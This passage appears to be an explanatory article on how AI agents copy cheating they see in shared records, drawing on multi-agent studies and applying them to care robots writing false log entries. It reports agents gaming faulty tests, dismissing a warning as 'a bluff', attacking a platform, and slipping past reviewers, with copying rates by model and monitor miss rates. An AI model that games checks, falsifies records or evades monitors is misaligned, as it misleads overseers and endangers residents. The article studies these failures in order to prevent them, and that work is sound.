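- 5% refused at first, then cheated.
- 24% objected, for example by warning others, auditing the library or refusing to go on.
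- 62% never noticed.

The agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences. One reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also running out of time, because each problem closed as soon as one agent solved it. Similar behaviour appeared in other runs, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of seeing others cheat from the effect of time pressure.

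Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, raises a similar doubt about the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the agents cited "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, but they probably found the message board where others discussed the attack only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### From AI teammates to human ones

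A false entry in a care log is the same text whether a nurse or a robot wrote it, so there is good reason to expect agents to copy people too, though it's hard to say how much. A model trained to be helpful might follow a nurse's example more readily than another agent's because she is its user. But Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The two sets of cheats may have differed in quality, so this isn't a clean test of whether human authorship affects copying.

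The tasks also differ, because Vaid's agents could pass the test only by cheating, while a robot can usually go and check on the resident. A robot would face the most similar temptation when it has fallen behind and the software requires an entry for every hour. Researchers could test whether it matters who wrote the false entries by showing a robot the same ones under a nurse's name and under another robot's.

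### Cleaning the record

The most direct remedy is to keep bad examples out of what the system reads. Agents in Vaid's study cheated much less when they had never seen a rejected cheat, though Vaid didn't test removing rejected cheats from the record. Removal has to be quick, since the shortcut in the DeepMind library spread in under half an hour. Removal also won't help an agent that has already read the example, so the developer should start a new conversation too. The comparison with fresh agents suggests that a new conversation removes most of the carry-over.

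A care home shouldn't delete entries from residents' records, but once somebody has identified the doubtful ones, it can keep them out of the robot's context. People who audit the records still need to see every entry. In the DeepMind study, agents discovered the cheating by reading the same library through which it had spread.

### Stating the rule beside the example

A general rule isn't enough to prevent cheating. Every agent in Vaid's experiments was told not to cheat, and so were the DeepMind agents. Specific notes next to the example worked better, though not equally well for every model.

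| Note added to the record | Model | Copying without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| An audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |

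On a ward, the note "Audit: nobody made this check, and the manager has withdrawn the entry" would probably work better than "Records must be accurate". But most Luna agents still cheated after reading a note like the first.

### Objections that others can see

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. In an experiment with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was already labelled as accepted, compared with 20% after the same warning when it had no label. A nurse who sees a colleague make a false entry should therefore object before the robot sees the system accept it.

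An honest example can backfire if it only shows failure. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the honest teammate also left the test failing but said it had explained why in its report, and cheating fell. Staff could likewise show the robot how to write "not checked, short of staff" and make sure the software accepts it.

Somebody also has to act on the objections. The DeepMind agents sent complaints through a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

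### Checking the final action

A check just before the robot acts can stop bad behaviour wherever it came from. Suppose a third of agents copy a cheat, as happened with Vaid's AI reviewer, and the check misses one attempt in 172, as that reviewer did. Only about 0.2% of agents would then get a cheat through. This assumes the check stays just as accurate while agents learn from each other, which is optimistic if they can also learn which cheats got through.

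A poor check can make the problem worse, because every cheat it accepts becomes an approved example. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes further tests that the agents can't see. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family, because copies of one model are likely to go wrong together.

The check also needs evidence from outside the shared record. If it compares a new entry with the rest of a padded log, a false reading will look normal. The robot's movement log would be a better comparison.
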